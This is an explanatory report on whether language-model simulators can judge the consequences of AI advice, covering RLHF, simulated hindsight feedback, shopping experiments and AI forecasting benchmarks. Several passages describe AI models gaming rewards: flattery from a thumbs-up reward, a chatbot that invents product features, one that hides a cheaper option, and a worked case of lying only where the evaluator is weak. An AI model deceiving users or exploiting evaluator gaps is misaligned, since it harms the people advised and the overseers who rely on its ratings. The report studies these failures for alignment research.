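# How reliably language-model simulators judge the consequences of AI advice

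## How a language model comes to judge consequences

A consequence simulator is a language model that describes or scores what would happen after a piece of advice or an action. Developers of AI assistants can use one instead of observing real outcomes. The assistant gives advice, the simulator predicts the result, and a person or another model rates the predicted result. Developers can use these ratings to test or train the assistant.

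Suppose a person asks an assistant whether to leave a steady job for a start-up. Such questions are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's assistant Claude and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance, and that 26% of those concerned careers. A warm reply encouraging the person to leave may read well and be rated highly immediately. But whether the advice was good depends on what happens later: whether the person resigns, whether the start-up survives, what the person earns and how they feel about it.

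Rating a reply by waiting to see what happens mostly doesn't work for training. Sorenson, Dahl and colleagues (2021), in *Do Startup Employees Earn More in the Long Run?*, followed Danish workers for ten years to learn how joining a start-up affects pay. Shorter studies lose participants. The economist Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, invited undecided people to toss a coin on a website, and 22,511 usable tosses led to 13,935 completed surveys after two months and 8,159 after six. Some of the advice worth testing is also bad, and someone would have to follow it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, cite "material and ethical difficulties" of this sort as their reason for simulating outcomes. Old chat logs are little help because, as Anthropic notes, they don't show how people acted afterwards.

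Developers usually rate the reply immediately. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same question, and a separate reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Training then adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring replies more often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this method from a statistician's point of view. Researchers call the assistant under training the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. The evaluator is the person or model whose rating becomes the reward.

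In foresight feedback, an evaluator rates the start-up reply right after reading it, so they have to guess what will happen, and the reply itself may influence their guess. In hindsight feedback, the evaluator rates the reply after seeing an outcome, real or simulated. Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses simulated outcomes.

Some evidence from real users suggests that their approval of advice doesn't always match how it turns out. In a separate study of conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic found that those with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher approval rate than the baseline. Approval fell below the baseline where the text suggested that users had acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had drafted. Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them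 still approved, so experiencing the outcome doesn't always correct the rating. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, which limits how well these findings generalize.

Training on a flawed rating can also make the assistant worse through reward hacking, in which it scores well on the training reward but does worse on what the reward was meant to measure. A likely case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company believes helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. Users in the trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release.

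### Five steps from advice to reward

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that predicting text well requires some model of the world that produced the text. For example, a language model given the start of a research project and asked for a report from a year later has to fill in what happened during that year. They expect such a model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings better than distant parts of the world. They also point out that it predicts only what would show up in data like its training data. If people who got rich at start-ups write about it more than people who went back to ordinary jobs, the model may predict success at start-ups too often.

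A rollout is one simulated sequence of events, from the advice to an outcome, and the horizon is the rollout's length. A full training cycle has five steps.

1. The policy writes advice. Its input is the person's message and its output is a reply, say "take the offer, but keep six months of savings". A reply can rest on a wrong picture of the person or the firm. If the message leaves out that the firm has eight employees, the policy may write as if it had two hundred.

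2. The user simulator, the part of the consequence simulator that plays the person, takes in the person's situation and the reply, and returns an action: resign, stay, ask for more time. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments the simulated customer reasons in writing and then picks one of three products or none. The danger here is a simulated person who behaves unlike a real one. Real people don't even predict themselves well. Among Levitt's coin-tossers who were certain beforehand that they would make a change, only about 80% had done so two months after a toss in favour of change, and fewer than half after a toss against it.

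3. The world part takes the situation and the action and returns events: the firm folds in month fourteen, and a new job takes three months to find. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of this prompt, so that rosy wording cannot leak into the predicted outcome. Errors come from false ideas about how the world works and from missing facts. In a text game of household chores, a world model trained by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, predicted the next observation exactly in 99.7% of cases where it followed from what the player had already seen, and in 26% of cases where it revealed something new. Grounding, which ties predictions to retrieved facts, executed code, measured data or a tested domain model, is one remedy.

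4. The evaluator reads the outcome and returns a score, or a preference between two outcomes. Even a perfect rollout can get the wrong score if the evaluator weighs things differently from the person who asked. Sorenson and colleagues found that people who join start-ups earn less on average; Levitt found that people who quit jobs tend to report being happier (though not because they joined start-ups in particular). An evaluator who looks only at pay and one who looks only at happiness could mark the same career move in opposite directions.

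5. The training algorithm takes in the ratings and changes the policy so that higher-rated replies become more likely. It has no way to tell a rating that good advice earned from one that came out of a mistake in steps 2 to 4, and it reinforces both. Doing well in a simulator because of its errors, and worse in reality, is model exploitation.

Steps 2 to 4 combine into one number. Write $x$ for the person's situation, $y$ for the reply, $a$ for the action, $o$ for the outcome and $r$ for the rating. The expected reward is

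$$R(x,y)=\sum_a P(a\mid x,y)\sum_o P(o\mid x,a)\,r(x,o),$$

or in words: average the ratings over the outcomes each action might lead to, then over the actions the reply might lead to.

Suppose the reply "go" leads 60% of people in this position to resign, and "wait" leads 30%. Suppose also that resigning lowers earnings by 12%, which is within the 10–15% loss that Sorenson and colleagues report for people who joined start-ups with fewer than 50 employees. If each reply's rating is the average percentage change in earnings, "go" scores −7.2 and "wait" scores −3.6. A user simulator in which every user follows the advice would score them −12 and 0, which ranks the replies correctly but makes the gap between them more than three times as large as it should be.

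### Scoring a prediction

A simulator is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If it gives each of a hundred start-ups a 70% chance of failure, about seventy should fail. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a simulator that gave every start-up the average failure rate would pass without distinguishing the riskier ones from the safer ones.

The Brier score also rewards telling them apart. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower is better. Here are two invented simulators forecasting whether four start-ups fail within three years:

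| Start-up | Failed? | Simulator A | Squared error | Simulator B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes (1) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 2 | yes (1) | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 3 | no (0) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | no (0) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score | | | 0.075 | | 0.286 |

Simulator B does worse than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. But it ranks the four firms in the same order as A, with the two that failed at the top.

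The job-changer needs to know what difference leaving would make, which a forecast of what will happen doesn't provide. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcomes between intervening and not intervening. Raw comparisons can be badly wrong about it. Danish start-up hires earned about 17% less over ten years than people hired by large, established firms, but Sorenson and colleagues trace nearly half of that gap to sorting: start-ups hire people who would earn less anywhere. A simulator that had learned only the raw gap would estimate nearly twice the earnings loss from joining a start-up. The average also hides differences by firm size. People who joined after the firm had passed 50 employees earned 2–4% more than comparable workers. These comparisons adjust for observed differences between workers, but unobserved ones may remain.

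Levitt used a coin toss to advise people who were struggling with a decision, so those told to quit their jobs and those told to stay should differ only by chance, even in ways nobody observed. The effect of quitting on these people is also more relevant to someone already torn than its effect on everyone with a job. On "Should I quit my job?", which drew 2,186 tosses, those who quit were 1.9 points happier after six months, on a ten-point scale, than those who stayed, but that difference may only reflect who quits. Levitt therefore compared everyone told to quit with everyone told to stay. Being told to quit raised quitting by only 7 percentage points, so he had to divide the difference in happiness between the two groups (about 0.36 points) by 0.07, which gives 5.2 and magnifies the noise about fourteenfold. The standard error is 2.3, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 9.7, on a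 scale where nobody can move more than nine points. Quitting probably helped this unusual group of volunteers, but the estimate is too imprecise to show by how much.

### Choosing, measuring and training

A result like Levitt's could be enough to choose between two replies but almost useless for telling someone how much happier they would be. The accuracy a simulator needs also depends on what its predictions are used for.

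Choosing between two replies requires the least accuracy from a simulator. If the true values are $V_1$ and $V_2$ and the simulator's errors are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the simulated gap is $(V_1-V_2)+(e_1-e_2)$. Any error common to both replies cancels, and the simulator ranks them correctly whenever the errors differ by less than the true gap. How much cancels depends on the replies. Too much optimism about start-ups distorts the comparison only a little when both replies recommend joining one, but a lot when one recommends joining and the other recommends staying put.

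Gao and colleagues tested this in their household game. They used a critic, a network that estimates the chance of eventually finishing the task, to compare pairs of possible actions by the states they led to. It ordered 57% of 195 pairs correctly. Its accuracy was near chance, at 53%, when its two estimates were close, and 71% in the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps. Among the 12 pairs where one action had succeeded in all three trial continuations and the other in none, it ordered 11 correctly. Even this mediocre critic helped the agent, which finished 66.4% of tasks when it picked among four candidate actions by their predicted consequences, against 56.9% when it picked by majority vote. But errors matter less across many small decisions, most of them unimportant, than in a single decision about a job.

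Estimating the size of a benefit or harm is harder, because errors no longer cancel. A simulator that predicts a 3% loss of earnings when the true loss is 12% would mislead someone who would give up 5% for more interesting work but not 12%, even though it correctly predicts that staying pays more. Ordinary preference data won't fix this. The standard model behind RLHF sets the probability that an evaluator prefers reply 1 to reply 2 at $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the replies' reward scores and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. As Liu and colleagues point out, such comparisons can identify only differences in reward, so they can't show whether both replies were good or both were terrible.

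Serving as a training reward is more demanding for a simulator than choosing between replies many times. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference, and training moves the policy towards replies that such a reward scores too highly. A simulator can order nearly all ordinary replies correctly and still misjudge the unusual ones that the policy learns to write. Liu and colleagues describe the common precaution of penalising the policy for drifting too far from the starting model.

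The size of predicted outcomes also matters, because a training reward is an average. If bold advice raises one person in ten's score by 30 points and lowers the other nine people's scores by 5 points each, the mean change is −1.5. If the simulator inflates the big gain to 50, the mean becomes +0.5 and training favours the bold advice, even though the simulator ranked every outcome correctly. Real data can correct this kind of error. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a method called WMRL, in which a language model predicts the results of automated research runs and those predictions become rewards. WMRL rescales the predictions with a mapping fitted on real runs at every training step. The mapping is monotone, meaning it never swaps the order of two predictions, so it can correct their size but not their order.

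Predicted consequences can still train a policy well. Gao and colleagues updated their agent once on labels from the world model and critic, with no task reward, and its success rate when acting alone rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. Labels from majority vote left it at 56.9%. They measured these rates in the game itself, so the results already include any sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance or accuracy on moving from a simulator to reality. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) separates "Sim RL", training against a language-model simulator, from "Real RL", training against a live search engine or terminal. Both projects can compare simulation with reality as often as they like, because a game episode ends within 40 steps and a terminal responds in seconds, but the person with the start-up offer must wait months for the first useful comparison.

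## What simulated hindsight corrects and what it assumes

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation avoids the wait for real outcomes by having a simulator supply one before anyone rates the advice. It responds to a common worry. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), for example, argues that ratings collected during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. Liang and colleagues add a reason to expect such ratings to be too optimistic. The assistant can raise its rating by making the evaluator expect a better outcome, so training rewards it for raising false hopes.

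### Whose beliefs set the value

The main example in their paper is a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three models has it. The chatbot can see the features and the customer can't. How well the customer ends up doing is the utility

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t;\theta).$$

The conversation ends at step $k$, and the sum covers the next $N$ steps. At each step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the world (for example, which features the televisions have), $a_t$ is what the customer does, and $r$ is the benefit to a customer with preferences $\theta$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later benefits count for less.

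Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind when the conversation ends: what they believe, how they feel, what they're paying attention to. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the average utility that follows if the world is in state $s$ and the customer acts from state of mind $z$. The foresight value is the utility that the customer expects:

$$\overrightarrow{V}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

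Here $b(\cdot\mid z)$ is the customer's own belief about the world, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that belief. The expected hindsight value replaces it with the simulator's belief:

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^{W}(\cdot\mid w)}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

$P^{W}$ is the probability the simulator assigns to each state of the world, given the information $w$. This information need not include the conversation.

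In both formulas, $z$ affects $EU$, as it should, because what customers believe affects what they buy. In the foresight value, $z$ also affects how good the customer thinks the purchase will be. Liang and colleagues want to remove this second influence.

Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot falsely claims that option A has 8K. The customer becomes 90% sure of it and buys option A, so the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A simulator that hasn't read the claim gives option A a 20% chance of having 8K, so the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. After an honest reply, the customer would have bought nothing, which is worth 0. Foresight feedback therefore favours the lie, while hindsight feedback favours honesty. Hindsight feedback ranks the honest reply higher whenever the simulator puts the chance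 of 8K below 50%, so the simulator doesn't need to know whether option A has it.

Liang and colleagues therefore argue that a flawed simulator can still train an honest assistant. They write that the simulator's inaccuracies "are not dependent on the AI output", so the assistant has no incentive to manipulate them. They say this holds even if the assistant's own model generates the simulated outcomes.

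They prove a narrower result in the appendix. If the evaluator sees only $N$ steps of what follows, the comparison between two policies is off by at most $\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible benefits at one step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and benefits between −1 and 1, the bound is 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. It covers only the error from stopping too early, and if the simulated steps are false, a longer rollout converges on the wrong value.

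### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues built shopping scenarios from items with eight features and a price. The assistants were two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and then picked the shop that had served it better. There were 11,000 of these comparisons for each assistant, including 1,000 set aside for validation.

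In the immediate-feedback version, the simulated customer judged the shops before learning how the purchase turned out. With "partial hindsight" it judged them after learning more about the purchase, and with "oracle hindsight" it judged them after seeing the full information. Neither kind of training used human ratings, so the paper's "RLHF" is, strictly speaking, training on a language model's immediate ratings.

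They scored true utility much as in the example above: 1 for buying an item with the required feature, −1 for buying one without it, and 0 for buying nothing. If the customer also cared about price, the score for an item with the required feature was the price of the cheapest item with that feature divided by the price the customer paid.

Llama-2-7B was trained with PPO, an algorithm in which the model being trained keeps writing new replies and a reward model scores them. Training on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Training on partial hindsight raised true utility to 0.18.

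Then 200 people tried two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on each kind of feedback using DPO, a method that learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

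| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' ratings before the outcome were almost equal, so a company that collected only those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer either one. Yet people advised by the immediate-feedback version did worse on average than if they had left without buying. That version gave false information in 80% of the scenarios, and the hindsight version in none.

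The study had 100 people per assistant but only ten scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, so each assistant's participants were reacting to the same ten sets of answers. The reported p-value for true utility, $4\times10^{-8}$, was calculated as if those participants were independent, which makes the sample seem larger than it effectively is. The result is good evidence that these particular answers led people to better or worse purchases, but weaker evidence about the size of the difference across other scenarios.

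The version that Liang and colleagues published in *Findings of the ACL* in July 2026 adds restaurant recommendations and online course advice. It also reports that training with simulated hindsight produced better alignment than RLHF in experiments and human evaluations. Training on the shopping task alone improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, an unrelated test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, when the feedback came with hindsight, but lowered it when the feedback was immediate.

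### Where the outcomes came from

These results could mean that a language model predicted consequences well enough for its predictions to be useful in training, or that telling evaluators the truth before they rate something is useful. The shopping experiments mostly support the second explanation.

In the appendix's prompts, the simulated customer has to choose an item, rate its satisfaction and compare two shops. No prompt calls for a prediction of what happens after the purchase. The outcome that matters is whether the item has the required feature, which is already in the scenario's product table. Liang and colleagues attribute a failure of partial hindsight to the lack of observations for "all other items", which implies that the customer did observe the item they bought. They say the method has no privileged information about real outcomes, but in the shopping task the outcomes very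 probably came from the true product table.

If so, the experiments show that correct hindsight makes a better training signal than an impression formed during the conversation. They don't show how often a language model would get the outcome right if it had to work it out. How a particular person's career will go after they join a start-up can't be looked up the way a television's resolution can.

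Using the assistant's own model as the simulator, which the theory allows, would add another risk: the two may believe the same false things.

Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants judging each. Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios can't establish near-perfect agreement, because even a true rate of 74% would produce ten matches out of ten about one time in twenty. The customer also had only one stated requirement, which makes them about the easiest kind of person to simulate.

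### Harmless errors and profitable ones

The television example shows a gap in the argument about independent errors. Suppose the simulator, which still hasn't read the conversation, has to guess and gives option A a 60% chance of having 8K when in fact it doesn't. The lie that leads the customer to buy now scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while the honest reply scores 0. The assistant can't change the 60%, as Liang and colleagues say, but it still gets a higher score from the error whenever it persuades someone to buy.

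The same thing happens in general. Let $\varepsilon(x,a)$ be the simulator's error in the average rating that follows action $a$ in situation $x$. If the simulator predicts people's actions perfectly, and $P(a\mid x,y)$ is the probability that reply $y$ leads to action $a$, then two replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ have a simulated gap that is wrong by

$$\sum_a\big[P(a\mid x,y_1)-P(a\mid x,y_2)\big]\,\varepsilon(x,a).$$

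The error $\varepsilon$ does not depend on the reply, as the theory requires. But the replies change how often people take each action, so they change how much each action's error counts. The sum is zero if the error is the same for every action, or if both replies lead people to act in the same way, though advice that changes nobody's actions is seldom worth testing. Otherwise, the sum is generally not zero.

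In the start-up example, "go" leads 60% of people to resign, "wait" leads 30% to resign, and resigning actually lowers earnings by 12%. A simulator that predicts resigning will raise earnings by 5% scores "go" at 3 and "wait" at 1.5, when the true values are −7.2 and −3.6. It ranks the two in the wrong order even though it was not shown the advice, and training on its scores would teach the assistant to advise people to resign.

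Simulated hindsight is safe only if the simulator's errors are about equal across the actions the advice might lead to. This is more plausible for a choice between two similar televisions than for a choice between staying in a job and leaving it, where a model may have far more information about one path than the other.

### How the wording gets back in

The discussion so far has assumed that the simulated person behaves exactly like a real one. The user simulator has to read the advice to predict whether a person would follow it. The theory permits this because $z$ stays inside $EU$, so that good advice can earn credit for changing what people do. But the assistant's words then still affect the reward through a language model, which may respond to wording differently from a person.

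In the start-up example, suppose the simulator is right that resigning leads to a 12% loss, but the assistant words "go" in a way that persuades 60% of real people and only 10% of simulated ones. The reply's simulated score is then −1.2, although its real value is −7.2. This harmful advice scores better than "wait", at −3.6, because most simulated people ignore it. Good advice can also earn a high score because simulated people follow it, even if real people don't.

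A chatbot's charm can also influence the evaluator. In the printed comparison prompt, the simulated customer sees both conversations in full and must say which shop's service was more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues say that the evaluator's feedback draws on both the simulated outcome and the earlier conversation, so learning that a purchase went badly should count against a charming chatbot but may not fully cancel the effect of its charm.

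An evaluator who saw only the outcome would be less swayed by how appealing the advice sounded, but couldn't tell from one outcome whether the advice was bad or sound but unlucky. Averaging over many rollouts corrects for luck, provided that good and bad results occur in the rollouts about as often as they would in reality.

### Is evaluator error removed or moved?

Hindsight simulation removes some of the chatbot's influence on the evaluator. Once an evaluator learns that the television lacks 8K, the chatbot's claim can no longer inflate their guess about that fact. But someone still has to predict anything that nobody can look up, and hindsight simulation uses a model to make that prediction. This helps if the model predicts better than a person who has just heard a sales pitch. It may well do so for many questions, but that has to be measured for each kind.

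Liang and colleagues report a failure in which training replaced one error with another, even though the revealed outcome was true. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. After training with partial hindsight, the chatbot named option A as the only one that met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The racks do adjust, so the customer has no reason to complain and never learns about option B. Under the paper's scoring, the purchase earns 770/950, or about 0.81, while the cheaper machine would have earned 1. This assistant no longer makes up features for the item it recommends, but it conceals a better one, because partial hindsight leaves out what the customer could have bought instead.

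Full information about the options would expose that omission. That information exists in a shop, but the person with the start-up offer would need to know how their life would have gone if they had stayed, and a simulator would have to invent that too.

### When a lie pays

How good does a simulator have to be before honesty is the better strategy? Say that a truthful reply always earns 3. A false reply earns 1 if the simulator spots the falsehood, which happens with probability $q$, and 5 if it doesn't. On average the false reply earns

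$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot 5=5-4q,$$

which is more than 3 only when $q$ is below 0.5. So it seems that a simulator can miss nearly half of all falsehoods and still reward honesty.

This is correct for an assistant that must either always lie or never lie, but real policies can behave differently in different situations. Suppose the simulator detects 90% of falsehoods in 80% of conversations, and only 10% in the other 20%, which are on subjects it has little information about. Its average detection rate is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$, well above the threshold.

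| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always truthful | 3.00 |
| Always false | 2.04 |
| False only where the simulator is weak | 3.32 |

The selective liar wins, earning 3 in the easy cases and $5-4\times0.1=4.6$ in the hard ones. If falsehoods score well on some recognisable kind of question, training makes them more common there, even if the assistant has no plan to deceive anyone and no information that a simulator exists.

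The thing to check is therefore whether the assistant can recognise any group of cases in which $q$ is below 0.5, rather than the average $q$. If such cases made up only 1% of conversations, lying in them would add 0.016 to the average reward, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model might be enough to prevent it. But the assistant would still have an incentive to lie in those conversations, and they could be the ones where a falsehood does the most damage.

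The simulator catches 74% of falsehoods spread evenly over all conversations, but 10% of the falsehoods that the trained assistant tells, though the simulator itself has not changed. Testing it before training would not reveal the lower rate.

The shopping experiments barely tested this weakness. If the outcomes came from the product table, a customer who bought the wrong television would always find out. Liang and colleagues also collected the simulated customer's comparisons in advance and, for PPO, trained a reward model on them, so training did not search directly for replies that exploited the simulator's mistakes. In their immediate-feedback runs, where both algorithms had an evaluator that false claims could fool, PPO left customers with significantly lower true utility than DPO. PPO keeps trying new replies while DPO learns from a fixed set, so the result hints that harder searching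 does more harm.

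## How accurately language models forecast real events

Forecasting tournaments directly test how well language models predict events that haven't happened yet. Entrants give probabilities for outcomes such as next month's petrol price or a company's decision to go public, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Using future events avoids a problem with tests on past ones, where a model may already have seen the answer.

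### How ForecastBench keeps score

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting tournament for AI systems. Karger, Bastani and colleagues presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates and public data. An example is whether a company's share price will be higher on a given date than it is today. The other half are "market questions", which come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or forecast public events. One of the institute's examples is whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

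The ForecastBench leaderboard compares AI systems with the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The superforecasters answered questions only once, on 21 July 2024. Newer AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for differences in difficulty.

For market questions, the measure of difficulty is the market's own error. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recomputed the scores from the benchmark's public code and data. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market price scored 0.100. The superforecasters' adjusted score is the difference, −0.017. This lead is modest, equivalent to always missing by about 29 percentage points instead of about 32.

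The leaderboard then adds the average difficulty of all market questions to the adjusted score. If the result is $b$, the published figure is the Brier Index,

$$100\,(1-\sqrt{b}),$$

on which higher is better and 100 is perfect. Without any adjustment, answering 50% every time would score 50. In August 2026 the average difficulty was 0.077, which put the superforecasters at 75.6 on market questions. In April they had stood at 80.3. Nobody had changed a forecast in between, but the pool of resolved questions had become harder, so index figures from different dates aren't comparable.

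### Parity with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines web searches with forecasts from several models. A test for equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to show a difference in accuracy, but they don't prove that the accuracies are equal.

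Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, leading 76.6 to 75.6 in Dominus's August figures. This was a little sooner than expected. Earlier in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds had extrapolated overall parity to November in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. It also noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which fits parity better than an AI lead. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with quantile questions, which ask for a spread of possible values instead of one probability. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written on 19 November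 after conversations with people at the institute, still used the July post as its ForecastBench evidence for parity.

Metaculus has newer human forecasts from tournaments in which AI bots and a team of "Pros" answer the same questions. It selects the Pros for their record on the site. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. The Pros could discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the Pros' probability, so zero is a tie.

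| Tournament | Bot team's average score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 on such a question could mean that the bots gave a 57% probability to something that happened, while the Pros gave it 70%. At −0.26, the latest figure, the two probabilities would be almost identical. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, found no significant difference between the teams (p = 0.935). The best individual forecasters were still human, with four of the ten Pros outscoring every bot, down from nine in spring.

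These results partly answer an objection from Good Judgment, which has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* argues that ForecastBench compares constantly improving models with people who worked largely alone two years ago, although superforecasters do better when they talk to each other and update their forecasts. The Metaculus Pros could do some of this over three days, and they no longer have a clear lead over the models. But they aren't the same people as Good Judgment's superforecasters, and 99 questions are too few to rule out a small lead.

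### Forecasting or copying the price

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment pointed out that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. A system could therefore score well by copying the market price. A consequence simulator has no such price to copy when it predicts, for example, whether a particular person will regret leaving their job.

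Dominus calculated that submitting the supplied price unchanged would score 70.93 on the August index. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than that price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close.

The institute also runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the second score is hardly better than answering 50% to every question. But these models have no access to current news, so their score without the price reflects only memory and reasoning.

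Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, separated the two ingredients using his own system, built mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. He used 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025, half of them market questions. The figures below cover only the market questions and aren't adjusted for difficulty, so they aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

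| Forecast | Brier Index | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 67.8 | 0.104 |
| Model with search and tools | 77.1 | 0.052 |
| Market price alone | 81.5 | 0.034 |
| Model with search, tools and price | 84.2 | 0.025 |

The first two rows are the ones relevant to simulating a private outcome. Without access to a price, the model was still well above chance, and search halved its mean squared error, but it remained less accurate than the price.

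Researchers still dispute whether the best systems add any information beyond the market price. Murphy found that none of the leading outside systems, including Cassi's, significantly beat the market price on his questions, though the calibrated version of his own system did. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, reached a similar conclusion about frontier models across 25 ForecastBench rounds, but found that superforecasters did add information in the one human round available. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but, by its own account, relied heavily on market trackers.

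Founders of forecasting start-ups told Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that their systems were making large profits on prediction markets. One said his had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. Sustained profits would require information that market prices don't reflect, but these are the founders' own accounts, and people whose bots lost money have less reason to mention it.

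Access to market prices doesn't make the comparison with humans unfair, because the superforecasters saw them too. Dominus quotes one who thought the market's 36% was "about right". A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying either, since two good forecasters of the same event should often agree. The dispute matters here because it affects how much of a model's tournament performance would carry over to questions without a market price.

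### Lucky winners and easy data

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects two further objections from superforecasters. The first is that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human mark by luck. Dominus's figures suggest this is a reasonable worry. About 90 of the 527 entries had results consistent with being neither better nor worse than the market. Two appeared to beat the market at the usual 95% level, which is about as many as chance would produce if none of the 90 had a real edge.

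Dominus justifies treating Cassi and the superforecasters as special cases by noting that other people had singled them out before the analysis. This works for the superforecasters, who were always the reference group, but less well for Cassi, which attracted attention by topping the leaderboard, presumably on many of the same forecasts. Metaculus handles this better by picking its ten-bot team on one set of questions and comparing the team with the Pros on another. The near-tie there can't come from choosing bots that happened to be lucky on the questions being compared.

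The second objection is that many questions on weather, sport and finance depend more on access to data than on judgement. The institute largely agrees about dataset questions, so it gives more weight to Cassi's result on market questions. Good Judgment replies that some market questions also depend mostly on data, since anyone with a sports database or climate records has most of what they need to forecast Messi's goals or a record July. For the person with the start-up offer, a model with good data might forecast the state of the industry well but be much worse at forecasting whether this firm will keep its promises.

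### Are the stated probabilities usable?

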